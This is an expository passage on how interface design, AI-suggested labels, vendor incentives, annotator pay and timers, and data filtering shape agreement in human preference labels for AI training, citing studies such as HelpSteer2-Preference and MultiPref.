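Experts have agreed somewhat more when comparing things side by side than when rating them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings in both formats, with five experts for each type of painting. Agreement between their rankings, where 1 means identical, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The gap tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception. Each expert made 612 comparisons per quality but gave only 50 ratings, although the researchers report that comparisons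 kept their advantage when they equalized the number of judgments. A five-point scale also leaves many of an expert's 50 paintings tied, which makes the rankings cruder.

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, found a smaller difference among professional translators. Krippendorff's alpha for English-to-German translations was 0.23 when translators marked errors in one translation at a time, 0.24 when they chose the better of two, and 0.36 when they marked errors in two translations side by side. Translators working on one at a time often flagged a mistake in one translation and missed the same mistake in another. Agreement that rises because translators catch more of these mistakes is not artificial.

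### The same posts in five interfaces

The arrangement of questions on the screen can change the labels. For *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues recruited 917 American annotators on Prolific and randomly assigned them to five versions of an interface. All five groups labeled the same 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, with the same definitions and three annotators per tweet. The versions differed only in the layout and order of the two questions.

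| Interface | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

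Annotators who saw both questions on one screen applied both labels least often. They may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing the two categories together may have made them exaggerate the difference. Kern and colleagues can't tell which, and suspect that this layout is the most common in practice because it takes the fewest clicks.

These shifts also affect agreement figures. Two people labeling at random would agree about hate speech 61% of the time if each used the label for 26.8% of tweets, and 55% if each used it for 33.5%. Changing the layout could therefore move percentage agreement by several points without changing how much annotators agree beyond chance.

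The researchers also compared each tweet's majority label across versions. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.63 and 0.74 for offensive language and between 0.48 and 0.60 for hate speech. Some of that disagreement must come from having different annotators, but the study can't show how much because no two groups used the same interface. The differences in the overall shares are firmer evidence because they are based on about 9,000 labels per version.

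To see whether the layout affected training, Kern and colleagues trained a separate copy of BERT, an older language model, on the labels from each version. They then tested all five copies on the combined labels from all versions. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to tweets with and without the label, ranged from 77% to 80% for offensive language and from 68% to 70% for hate speech. The copy trained on one-screen labels did worst on offensive language. The copies did no better on labels from their own version than on those from other versions.

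The effect on the models was real but modest. The copies' predictions also matched each other more closely than the majority labels did, with alphas of 0.68 to 0.90 for offensive language and 0.75 to 0.84 for hate speech. Training apparently averaged out some of the noise, but it can't remove a shift that affects every label in the dataset, so the researchers suggest using several layouts within one project.

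Preference interfaces often include several questions about the same pair of answers, such as which is more helpful and which is safer. Nobody appears to have repeated the five-version experiment on such questions. But they are matters of opinion, and Kern and colleagues note that survey questions about opinions are more sensitive to wording and order than questions about facts.

### The order of questions and items

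In an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues describe, annotators labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second. In their own experiment, with two screens per tweet, the difference was in the same direction but only 1.4 percentage points. Question order can matter, but the size of its effect varies too much to correct for afterwards.

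The order of items can also affect annotators' labels, as it did in a 2024 study summarized in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (2026), a set of course slides by Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter. The slides list three ways this can happen. An annotator's judgment may drift toward the previous item, an item may look different by contrast with the one before it, or the work may get worse as the annotator tires.

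Showing every annotator the items in the same order can create artificial agreement. Suppose half of all annotators would call a mildly rude answer harmful if they saw it alone, 80% would after seeing a very polite answer, and 20% would after seeing a violent one. If everyone sees the polite answer first, two annotators agree 68% of the time. If half see the polite answer first and half see the violent one, they agree 50% of the time, the same as with no context. Eckman and colleagues recommend giving each annotator the items in a different random order. Context still affects individual labels, but it no longer pushes all annotators the same way.

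### Labels suggested by an AI model

A company can save work by having an AI model label the items first and asking annotators to check its labels. Unlike annotators who consult a chatbot in secret, these annotators see suggestions that the company chose, and they all see the same ones.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* tested the effect of suggested answers on a subjective task with 410 crowd workers. In the main experiment, they read 200 excerpts from conversations among New Yorkers about vaccines and community support, and chose which of 20 themes applied, such as mistrust of vaccines or wanting to get back to normal. Five people labeled each excerpt. One group had no help, while the others saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, as text labeled as AI-generated, or as options already highlighted.

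Without suggestions, a majority of annotators chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, a majority chose between 81% and 87% of them. The share of GPT-4's themes that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted those themes in advance.

Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on each excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with them, partly because those with suggestions also had to say how useful they were. Annotators with suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the community, but they did about as well as the others on test questions about the excerpts.

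The mix of labels also changed. Majorities of unaided annotators found four excerpts in which people based decisions about vaccination on data, while majorities of those who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19. A health department planning a campaign could have drawn quite different conclusions about what persuades people, depending on which set of labels it used.

The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much more accurate. F1, a common score for models, combines the share of correct labels a model finds with the share of its labels that are correct. The same GPT-4 output had an average F1 of 0.47 when scored against the unaided majority's labels and 0.79 when scored against the assisted majority's.

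### Correction or anchoring

Annotators may accept a suggestion because it points out something they missed (correction) or because it is the first answer they see and looks plausible (anchoring). Correction is a reasonable explanation for some of the change in the New York experiment. Annotators had 20 themes to remember and could easily overlook one, so GPT-4 may have reminded them of themes that applied.

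All five annotators chose 38% of GPT-4's themes when the interface highlighted them, but only 28% in one of the text versions. This difference is evidence of anchoring. The highlighting added no information about the excerpts, so it probably worked by making the suggestions more noticeable or easier to accept.

The result for a second model is less clear. Some annotators saw suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and Llama's F1 against their labels was also 0.79, up from 0.44. People may follow whichever model they see, or both groups of annotators may have moved toward the same, better set of labels, since the two models' labels already resembled each other, with an F1 of 0.62. Comparing the two groups' labels directly would help to settle this.

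When a task has correct answers, researchers can check how many bad suggestions people accept. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers attributed the figures to an AI but had written them themselves and planted errors. People caught 82% of errors in the digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules.

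At that last rate, a majority of five people working independently would accept the wrong figure 82% of the time, and the company would see fairly consistent approval of a mistake. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement may overstate quality when annotators all see the same suggestions. But their study had no group without suggestions, so some of these people might have made the same mistakes on their own.

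The experiment also showed that annotators rejected fewer suggestions when disagreeing took more effort because they had to type in the right figure. These annotators missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy hardly changed. People with favorable attitudes to AI missed more errors than skeptics did. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of annotators made no meaningful difference, and neither did starting with three correct suggestions instead of three wrong ones.

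When annotators disagree about which of two answers is better, often neither choice is a mistake, so a suggested answer can raise agreement without correcting any errors. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A, but half of all annotators accept whatever the interface suggests. If it suggests A, 80% of the labels favor A, and the chance that two annotators agree rises from 52% to 68%. If it suggests B, 70% of the labels favor B, and agreement still rises to 58%, even though the suggestion has reversed the majority, as a strict guideline can.

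A developer could measure anchoring by suggesting A to a random half of the annotators and B to the rest. Suppose 60% of annotators would choose A if the suggestions had no influence, but 80% choose it when A is suggested and 30% when B is suggested. Two annotators picked at random from the combined groups would then agree about 50% of the time, so varying the suggestion would also stop it from creating consensus.

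Using suggestions from several models might not have the same effect, because models tend to resemble each other more than they resemble people. GPT-4's themes in the New York experiment were closer to Llama's than to those of the unaided annotators. Dsouza and Kovatchev also labeled their items with several small language models, using the probability each model assigned to the two replies. Weighted kappa was at least 0.75 for the pairs of models they compared, but 0.43 for the students' paired scores. The items on which the models disagreed were almost never those on which the students had disagreed.

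## What data vendors reward and what workers report

A developer that buys preference labels can see how often annotators agree, how fast they work and what the labels cost, but not whether they thought about the answers they compared. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) for work it can only partly observe. The problem arises twice, because the developer pays a vendor and the vendor pays the annotators.

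### Rewarding what the buyer can measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) examines jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. If the parts compete for the same time and attention, a strong reward for the measurable part draws effort away from the rest. Teachers who earn bonuses for test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity. A flat wage can then work better than any bonus, as long as people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

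An annotator can spend time weighing the two answers or working out which label a reviewer will accept. Suppose an annotator on a flat wage is happy to spend six minutes on each pair, and that spending $T$ minutes instead is as unwelcome as losing

$$\frac{(T - 6)^2}{2}$$

cents. On a flat wage, the annotator has no reason to think about the reviewer and spends all six minutes weighing the answers.

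The vendor then adds a bonus for labels that pass review. On a contested pair, thinking more about the answers doesn't help a label pass, but each minute spent predicting the reviewer's choice adds 2 cents to the expected bonus. The annotator does best to spend eight minutes on the pair, all of them predicting that choice. If one answer contains a factual error, careful reading might add 3 cents a minute, because the reviewer probably knows about the error. The annotator then spends nine minutes reading.

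| Pay | Type of pair | Minutes weighing the answers | Minutes predicting the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage | Either | 6 | 0 |
| Wage plus bonus | One answer has a factual error | 9 | 0 |
| Wage plus bonus | Contested | 0 | 8 |

More labels would pass review on both types of pair, so the vendor would think the bonus was working. Real annotators wouldn't switch so completely, since many care about doing the job well and they learn more from the first minute of reading than from the ninth, but the direction of the change doesn't depend on the invented numbers.

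Holmström and Milgrom also suggest putting the measurable and unmeasurable parts of the work into separate jobs. A vendor could pay some annotators a bonus for checking facts and pay others a flat wage to say which answer they prefer.

### The vendor's own incentives

The data vendor Mercor says in its guide to annotator pay that a vendor charging a fixed price per task keeps whatever it doesn't spend, so it gains by hiring the cheapest annotators, reviewing as little as possible and keeping its methods secret. Mercor instead charges a percentage of annotators' hourly pay. It admits that this gives vendors a reason to recommend overqualified people. With a 30% fee, for example, a vendor would earn $6 an hour from an annotator paid $20 an hour and $30 from one paid $100.

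Mercor has an interest in recommending the pricing model it sells, but neither model rewards a vendor for reporting disagreement. A vendor that delivers divided labels on contested pairs has to convince the client that its annotators weren't careless, which it doesn't have to do when the labels match.

Vendors know that agreement is an imperfect measure. Surge AI illustrates this with a logic puzzle in which Jack, who is married, is looking at Annie, whose marital status is unknown, and Annie is looking at someone unmarried. The puzzle asks whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes whether or not Annie is married, but annotators who miss this can agree on the wrong answer. Scale AI says it expects different levels of agreement depending on how subjective a task is, and it also uses gold questions that experts have answered. For tasks with no true answer, it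 suggests treating annotators as representatives of different parts of a larger population.

That is a sensible policy, and better than demanding 90% agreement on everything. But a vendor still has to choose how much agreement to expect. If it bases that level on past projects that screened out dissenters, it will expect too much agreement from new annotators.

Scale AI also says that Stability AI, which develops image models, compared interfaces and rating categories partly by how much annotators agreed, and ended up with more data and higher agreement. A clearer interface could raise agreement by reducing mistakes, but an interface could also raise it by giving annotators fewer ways to disagree, like the one that asks Ana and Ben only which wedding toast is better.

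### What annotators earn

Pay for this work varies widely. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP news agency report published by Dawn, describes a Venezuelan worker in Colombia who earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task on five platforms. According to the report, Remotasks, a subsidiary of Scale AI, pays about one cent for tasks that can take several hours. Scale AI told AFP that its rates match or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates, which is incompatible with paying one cent for hours of work.

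Outlier, a Scale AI subsidiary, was offering experts $30 to $50 an hour. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports that platforms now recruit specialists at $100 an hour or more, and Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reports that some bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors earn hundreds of dollars an hour.

The most detailed figures on ordinary American data workers come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. The two groups surveyed 160 people, recruited through social media and workers' networks, and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 vendors and included search raters and content moderators as well as people who rate chatbots. They earned a median of $15 an hour and were paid for a median of 29 hours a week.

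Many workers waited at their computers for work, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. Someone with the median wage and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would earn about $11.75 an hour, counting the waiting time.

High pay may give annotators time to think, but it also gives them more to lose, so it doesn't protect dissent if they can lose the job for it. In a hypothetical example, a specialist earns $100 an hour on a project with 100 hours left and could earn $20 an hour elsewhere, so removal would cost them $8,000. If each unusual label adds a one-in-a-thousand risk of removal, it costs the specialist $8 on average. For a rater who earns $15 an hour, could earn $12 elsewhere and also has 100 hours left, the same risk costs 30 cents.

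### Timers that turn hourly pay into a piece rate

In a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 69% of workers had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of these felt that the time was often too short for accurate work. A worker at the vendor Telus described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that might last three hours. If the check took ten minutes, the worker expected to be paid for only five. At the $14 an hour that other Telus workers reported, taking twice the allotted time would reduce pay to $7 an hour.

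An hourly contract with a cap like this pays a fixed amount for any task that reaches the cap, as a piece rate would. Mercor lists a maximum paid time among its options for clients and warns that this limit discourages people from taking complex tasks.

A former Outlier worker described a harsher rule, under which some tasks expired after an hour and paid nothing. An annotator still undecided after 55 minutes has a strong reason to submit something, and the safest choice is the label most likely to pass review.

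Time limits can also change which items get labeled. More than 60% of respondents said they at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because the estimated time was too short. Suppose half of the pairs in a project are clear, with 90% agreement, and half are contested, with 52%. Average agreement is 71%. If annotators skip half of the contested pairs because these take longer to judge, the average rises to 77% even though no label has changed. Skipped pairs may go to other annotators, so the effect depends on whether the vendor eventually gets them labeled.

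*How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (Bansal, The Guardian, September 2025) reports on people who rate Google's AI for the vendor GlobalLogic. It describes one rater whose time per task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In those 15 minutes, the rater had to read, fact-check and rate a response of roughly 500 words, sometimes more.

Specialists have described similar cuts. For *You Could Be Next*, a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 people who produce AI training data. Nearly all the Mercor workers among them said that projects became more demanding over time while deadlines tightened and pay fell. One retail specialist's time limit per task dropped from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. The specialist switched off the software that tracked working time and asked chatbots for help.

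A television writer in the same feature stopped the timer while reading instructions and after going over the limit, and worked those minutes unpaid. If many people do this, the vendor's records will understate how long careful work takes, and managers who rely on those records may shorten the limit again.

### Reviewers and agreement meetings

Reviewers score the work of many annotators. A job advertisement for a *Human Data Reviewer* at Mercor asks for people who can follow "nuanced instructions without deviation". That is reasonable for checking whether a legal brief cites the right statute, but it makes the client's taste the standard when the reviewer is judging tone.

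A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the projects were subjective but that the company liked to call them objective. The worker was an expert in business, but reviewers who lacked that expertise marked down the worker's answers. Managers sometimes discouraged appeals as too much work and advised people to raise their average by submitting more good tasks. In effect, the annotator has to match one reviewer, much as output agreement requires matching one peer, but the reviewer's decision is hard to overturn.

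Some raters must also settle disagreements with each other. Bansal's Guardian report describes meetings that GlobalLogic raters held to reach a consensus when their ratings differed. According to one rater, in practice the more domineering person pushed the other into changing their answers.

How much such a meeting distorts the labels depends on who wins. Suppose opinion divides 60 to 40 in favor of answer A, and pairs of raters meet whenever they disagree. Pairs disagree 48% of the time before meeting and never afterwards. If forceful people are equally common on both sides, each side wins half of the disputes and A still gets 60% of the labels. The labels still reflect overall opinion, but the agreement figure is useless as a measure of how often raters agreed independently.

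If people who prefer A win 80% of the disputes, perhaps because they are more confident that others share their view, A's share rises to

$$0.36 + 0.48 \times 0.8 = 0.744$$

A reward model would then learn a score gap of about 1.1 between the answers instead of 0.4.

Meetings can also correct mistakes. A rater who has found a false claim can point it out, which gives the other rater a good reason to change the rating. A vendor could tell these corrections apart from artificial agreement by saving the ratings from before the meeting and asking raters why they changed them.

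### Removal without an explanation

Annotators often don't know what would make them lose their job. Only 14% of the respondents to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey found the metrics for staying in good standing completely clear. Many had been suspended at some point, though the report gives the share inconsistently, as "nearly a quarter" and as 31%. Of those suspended, 88% weren't paid during the suspension.

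One Outlier worker lost access to their account for three months for breaking unspecified community guidelines. Support sent what looked like a template reply, and the worker regained access only after a manager intervened. Contractors who did AI work for Uber, including some on Google projects, also complained of dismissals without clear explanations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

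In an essay excerpted by Longreads (2026), a screenwriter named Fowler described being hired for and dropped from seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor responded that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible when projects change.

Many of these removals probably had nothing to do with anyone's opinions, since clients cancel projects and automated systems flag the wrong accounts. But annotators who don't know why a colleague was removed may avoid anything that could have been the reason. The television writer whom Dzieza interviewed saw people mention in the team chat that they had gone over a time limit, and the next day they were gone. Managers had also threatened to remove people who worked too slowly. The writer feared being next and began working unpaid. The same fear could lead annotators to avoid unusual labels, even if the vendor has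 never removed anyone for one.

### How far worker testimony goes

Workers at different companies independently describe pressure to hurry and to satisfy reviewers, which is good evidence that annotators feel this pressure but weak evidence of how common it is. People with complaints are more likely to answer a survey that circulates through union and worker networks, and 160 respondents are a small part of the workforce. The Nation (2025) cites an estimate that Google alone may rely on as many as 12,000 contract AI workers.

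Fear of losing work has the opposite effect. Most of Dzieza's interviewees used pseudonyms because they feared retaliation, and confidentiality agreements kept them from describing their tasks in detail. A complaint reported by Fortune (2025) accused GlobalLogic of restricting what raters could say to each other about pay and conditions. One team leader said the company introduced the policy after the leader circulated a union survey.

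For a larger survey, described in WageIndicator's *Ghostwork*, Ter Hoeven's research team posted a short questionnaire as a task on several European platforms, and more than 5,000 people completed it. This method reaches workers with no interest in organizing but misses those the platforms have already removed. Many respondents were highly educated.

This testimony does not establish how many labels changed, because workers could give the same interviews whether the number was small or large. Suppose a fifth of the pairs in a dataset are contested and 40% of annotators hold the minority view on each. If one in ten of those annotators gives the majority's answer to stay out of trouble, 0.8% of all labels change and agreement on the contested pairs rises from 52% to 54%. If half do, 4% of all labels change and agreement rises to 68%.

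Even a changed label may not affect a model. Google told the Guardian that raters' scores are one of many inputs it uses to measure how well its systems work, and that the scores don't directly affect its models. Vendors and developers could resolve much of this uncertainty by recording each annotator's first label, any later change and the reviewer's decision.

### What hourly pay and expert review can fix

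Vendors have a reasonable case that their newer methods reduce careless work. Mercor recommends hourly pay because per-task pay encourages people to rush, take shortcuts and choose the easiest items. It reports that many leading AI labs it works with have adopted hourly pay. The planet-hunting experiment supports the claim about rushing, since workers paid by the minute took longer and were more accurate than those paid per task. Hourly pay should also keep more of the long, difficult comparisons in the dataset, provided nobody caps the paid time.

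Recruiting experts also helps reduce errors from raters judging material they don't fully understand. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that Google used to encourage raters to skip material that required expertise they lacked, but in late 2024 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A doctor judging medical answers doesn't face that problem. Expert reviewers can also catch mistakes that several hurried generalists would all miss, which makes the remaining agreement more meaningful.

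The companies told Dzieza that they need tracking software to record hours accurately and to stop people from using AI, because they sell human expertise. An annotator who secretly copies a chatbot's preference adds no information about human values.

These measures do less for contested items. Mercor advises clients who pay by the hour to monitor each annotator's efficiency and manage obvious outliers. An annotator who reads slowly because a pair is hard to compare can look the same as one who is padding hours. Expertise also settles fewer disputes about values than about facts. A lawyer can say whether a contract clause is valid, but has no special authority on whether a chatbot should sound stern when explaining it.

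### The end of Mechanical Turk

Amazon Mechanical Turk, where researchers ran many of the experiments on pay and selection, closed on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon's notice *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Amazon's labeling services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, can no longer send work to Mechanical Turk annotators.

Annotators on Amazon's MTurk had little protection. Krista Pawloski, who began working on the platform in 2008, writes in *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race* that buyers could refuse to pay for finished work without repercussions, and that Amazon regularly removed people without explanation. But annotators could choose between buyers, and Turkopticon, a worker-led organization that Pawloski helps run, collected more than half a million reviews of buyers. An annotator with unusual opinions could use these reviews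 to avoid buyers that rejected honest work.

Pawloski names Outlier, Mercor, Telus, Appen and Prolific among the competitors that had been taking Mechanical Turk's business. Prolific lets researchers post studies directly, while Mercor hires people for managed projects. According to Dzieza, Mercor workers often know the client only as "the client" and can't tell anyone if they learn who it is. They can leave a project, but the secrecy makes it harder to compare clients or warn others about one that punishes disagreement.

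A managed project also gives a vendor more ways to produce agreement, because the same company can interview, train, time, review and remove each annotator. In 2022, Anthropic collected preference data mainly from Mechanical Turk workers whom it didn't filter by agreement. Developers can still collect data that way on other platforms, but a managed vendor is likely to do some filtering before the developer sees a label.

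The closure makes research harder too. Lee (2026), in *Changes to key digital platforms may impact Nebraska research projects*, told researchers at the University of Nebraska to review and update their approved study plans. Anyone who now repeats one of the older pay experiments will have to use another platform, with different workers and rules, so a different result could come from the change of platform.

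### From choosing answers to writing criteria

Vendors increasingly ask experts to write rubrics, which are detailed criteria for scoring answers, instead of choosing between two answers. Dzieza explains that chatbots that learned from people's ratings became good at sounding intelligent but remained unreliable. Models improved faster at programming, because a computer can automatically test whether code works. AI companies now pay professionals to write rubrics that can serve as tests in fields such as finance and advertising.

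One worker writes a rubric for a request, another grades the rubric, and others use it to score a model's answers or write an ideal answer. Mercor, which Fortune (2026) reports hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, has many of them score answers with rubrics. In its advice on instructions, Mercor tells clients to make rubrics comprehensive and "as objective as possible", and to share them with all the experts on a project.

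Rubrics move disagreement to an earlier stage, when someone writes the criteria. Suppose an expert writes a rubric for condolence letters that awards 2 points for naming the person who died, 2 for offering specific help and 3 for leaving out religion. Letter A names the person, offers to cook dinner and includes a prayer, so it scores 4. Letter B only names the person, but it scores 5 because it leaves out religion.

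| Points for leaving out religion | Letter A | Letter B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 5 | B |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | A |

Anyone can see whether a condolence letter contains a prayer, so annotators will agree almost perfectly when they apply a rubric that penalizes prayer, whether the penalty is small or large. But which letter wins depends on how much the rubric's author minds religion in a condolence letter. If four in ten people would have welcomed the prayer, the labels don't record that. A second expert who checks the rubric for clarity might not object to the size of the penalty.

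The demand for objectivity can also change what the rubric measures. Someone writing a rubric for condolence letters may replace "Is the letter kind?" with "Does the letter name the person who died?" because graders will agree more about the second question. A model can then learn to insert the name without writing kinder letters.

Rubrics have an advantage over a bare choice between A and B because they make the author's standards explicit. A developer can find the criterion that decided the result and ask other people whether they accept it, though confidentiality agreements usually prevent outsiders from doing the same. To measure disagreement about what makes an answer good, a developer could have several experts independently write rubrics for the same request, score the same answers with each rubric, and count how often the winner changes. Agreement among graders who share one rubric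 doesn't measure this.

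## How much agreement in preference datasets reflects shared values

Published kappas for preference datasets run from 0.27 to 0.89. Much of the gap comes from when researchers measured agreement. They calculated the lowest figure from the labels as annotators gave them, and the highest after researchers and vendors had discarded the labels that fitted worst. Annotators on the high-scoring projects may also have been more careful.

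### Published agreement rates

The oldest figures are useful because they include agreement among the researchers themselves, who did not risk being dropped by a vendor for disagreeing. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, researchers choosing the best of four texts agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. They agreed with Scale AI's annotators on 38% of choices in one task and 46% in another. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a later OpenAI project with two options per choice, annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

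An agreement rate of 73% can result from very different sets of opinions. Two annotators would reach it if opinion divided 84 to 16 on every pair, or if they agreed 90% of the time on 55% of the pairs and opinion divided 60 to 40 on the rest. A buyer who sees only the average can't tell which is closer to the truth.

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reports agreement in the same range. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a lower figure, but that figure measures how often workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers, so it isn't directly comparable.

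Later projects collected several labels per item. NVIDIA released two successors to HelpSteer2, described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025). MultiPref, another open dataset, has four labels for each of about 10,000 pairs, two from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from ordinary crowd workers (*ResponseRank*, 2025). *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) calculates how much the four labels agree.

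Two other projects set out to record disagreement. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people £9 an hour to talk with chatbots about topics of their choice, including controversial ones, and to rate the answers on a slider. They gave the raters no guidelines on what makes an answer good. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) paid 100 people in the United States $15 an hour to use their own values to rate how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were.

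The table also includes three recent test sets. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether chatbots support users' control over their own lives, *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) covers generated images, and *LegalRewardBench* (2026) covers legal questions.

| Dataset | Labels per item | Treatment of disagreement | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
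| InstructGPT | Mostly one | OpenAI screened annotators in advance | 72.6% among screened annotators, 77.3% among unscreened ones |
| Anthropic, 2022 | One | No filtering by agreement | About 63%, between researchers and workers |
| *HelpSteer2* | 3 to 5 | Researchers kept the three closest ratings and deleted samples with wide spreads | Kappa 0.465 at first, 0.791 at the end |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | 3 to 5 | The same, and researchers deleted near-ties | Kappa 0.489 at first, 0.878 at the end |
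| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | 3 to 5 | The same as HelpSteer2, with near-ties still in the release | Kappa 0.890 at the end |
| MultiPref | 4 | All four labels count | Kappa 0.268 |
| PRISM | 1 | Nobody else judges the same item | None possible |
| PluriHarms | 100 | All ratings count | Widest spread on requests of medium to high harm |
| *Omni-Reward* | 3 | Researchers deleted samples without a consensus | Alpha 0.701 |
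| *HumanAgencyBench* | 5.2 on average | Researchers averaged the ratings | Alpha 0.320, between each person and the average of the others |
| *Verifiable Visual Rewards* | 3 | Ties count as a label | 83.8% without ties, kappa 0.49 with them |
| *LegalRewardBench* | A second check on 5% of pairs | People verify scores based on a rubric | About 80% |

The kappas for MultiPref and the HelpSteer family give large disagreements more weight than small ones, so they can't be compared with an unweighted kappa. The choice of measure also makes a large difference in the image study, where annotators look nearly unanimous if one counts only the pairs on which both chose a winner, but much less so if one includes ties. The legal figure comes from about 67 pairs, so its margin of error is roughly ten percentage points either way.

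PRISM can't have an agreement rate because each person judges answers to their own requests. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) describes the same arrangement for Community Alignment, the multi-country dataset that used the science-essay question as an attention check. A developer can train on such data without learning whether a second person would have agreed.

### What selection does to kappa

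HelpSteer2-Preference is the clearest case, because it reports the kappa at each step and the annotators did no further work between steps. Annotators compared two answers using six grades, from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They could reject both answers but couldn't call a tie. The raw kappa was 0.489.

The researchers then kept the three closest labels for each pair and deleted the 10% of pairs where those labels were more than two points apart. If four annotators gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three would be −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair would be deleted. Kappa rose to 0.843. Finally, they dropped the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero, which raised kappa to 0.878. One of their examples is −1, −1 and 1, an ordinary disagreement over a close call in which two people slightly preferred the first answer and one slightly preferred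 the second.

Kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.878 without any annotator changing a label. The researchers wanted to avoid training on pairs for which they couldn't confidently estimate the "ground-truth preference". That makes sense where such a preference exists, but contested pairs don't have one, and the final kappa mostly reflects how the researchers chose the labels.

*HelpSteer2* also kept only the three closest ratings for each sample. Three people rated each sample at first, and two more joined if those three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Samples had an average of 3.41 annotators, which implies that about a fifth went to five people. Keeping three ratings per sample and then deleting about 10% of samples would remove roughly 21% of the annotations, but *HelpSteer2* reports that its researchers and Scale AI excluded about half. Most of the excluded annotations must therefore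 have been lost to other checks, including Scale AI's removal of annotators who often disagreed with others.

The researchers knew that some of these differences came from "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences", and chose the two-point limit as a compromise between losing data and keeping noise. HelpSteer3-Preference adds a stricter rule, which removes a sample if even one annotator calls both answers invalid. Under this rule, Ben, who disliked both wedding toasts, could have removed that pair by calling both invalid.

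For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues restored the labels that HelpSteer2 had discarded. They measured each annotator's preference as the difference between that person's scores for the two answers, and found a kappa of 0.389. Part of the drop from 0.465 comes from this method, since the difference between two scores includes the noise in both.

The raw labels show some agreement, but it is moderate at best, and strong agreement appears only after selection. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. On the rest, annotators favored the same answer or had at most slight preferences.

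### Majority votes, adjudication and deletion

To imitate typical training data, *ResponseRank* drew one of MultiPref's four labels at random for each pair. This can still preserve minority views across the dataset. If 40% of annotators prefer longer answers, then across many similar pairs about 40% of the labels will favor the longer answer, although no single pair shows disagreement.

Other rules change the proportions. Suppose three annotators judge each of many pairs, and 60% of all annotators prefer the shorter answer. The last column is the score gap that a reward model would learn in favor of shorter answers.

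| Rule | Pairs left | Share won by the shorter answer | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one label at random | 100% | 60% | 0.4 |
| Keep the majority's choice | 100% | 65% | 0.6 |
| Delete the pair unless all three agree | 28% | 77% | 1.2 |
| A senior annotator who likes short answers settles split votes | 100% | 94% | 2.7 |
| A senior annotator who likes long answers settles split votes | 100% | 22% | −1.3 |

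Requiring three matching labels cubes the odds of 60 to 40, which exactly triples the gap in log-odds. Adjudication has the largest effect here because the votes split on 72% of the pairs, and one person's taste then decides all of those pairs.

These rules work better when annotators disagree by mistake and would agree if they took more care. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the most common label from three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Discussion had a larger effect. The researchers agreed with each other on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. They may have corrected each other's errors or persuaded each other to adopt a shared taste, and the 95% figure doesn't show which.

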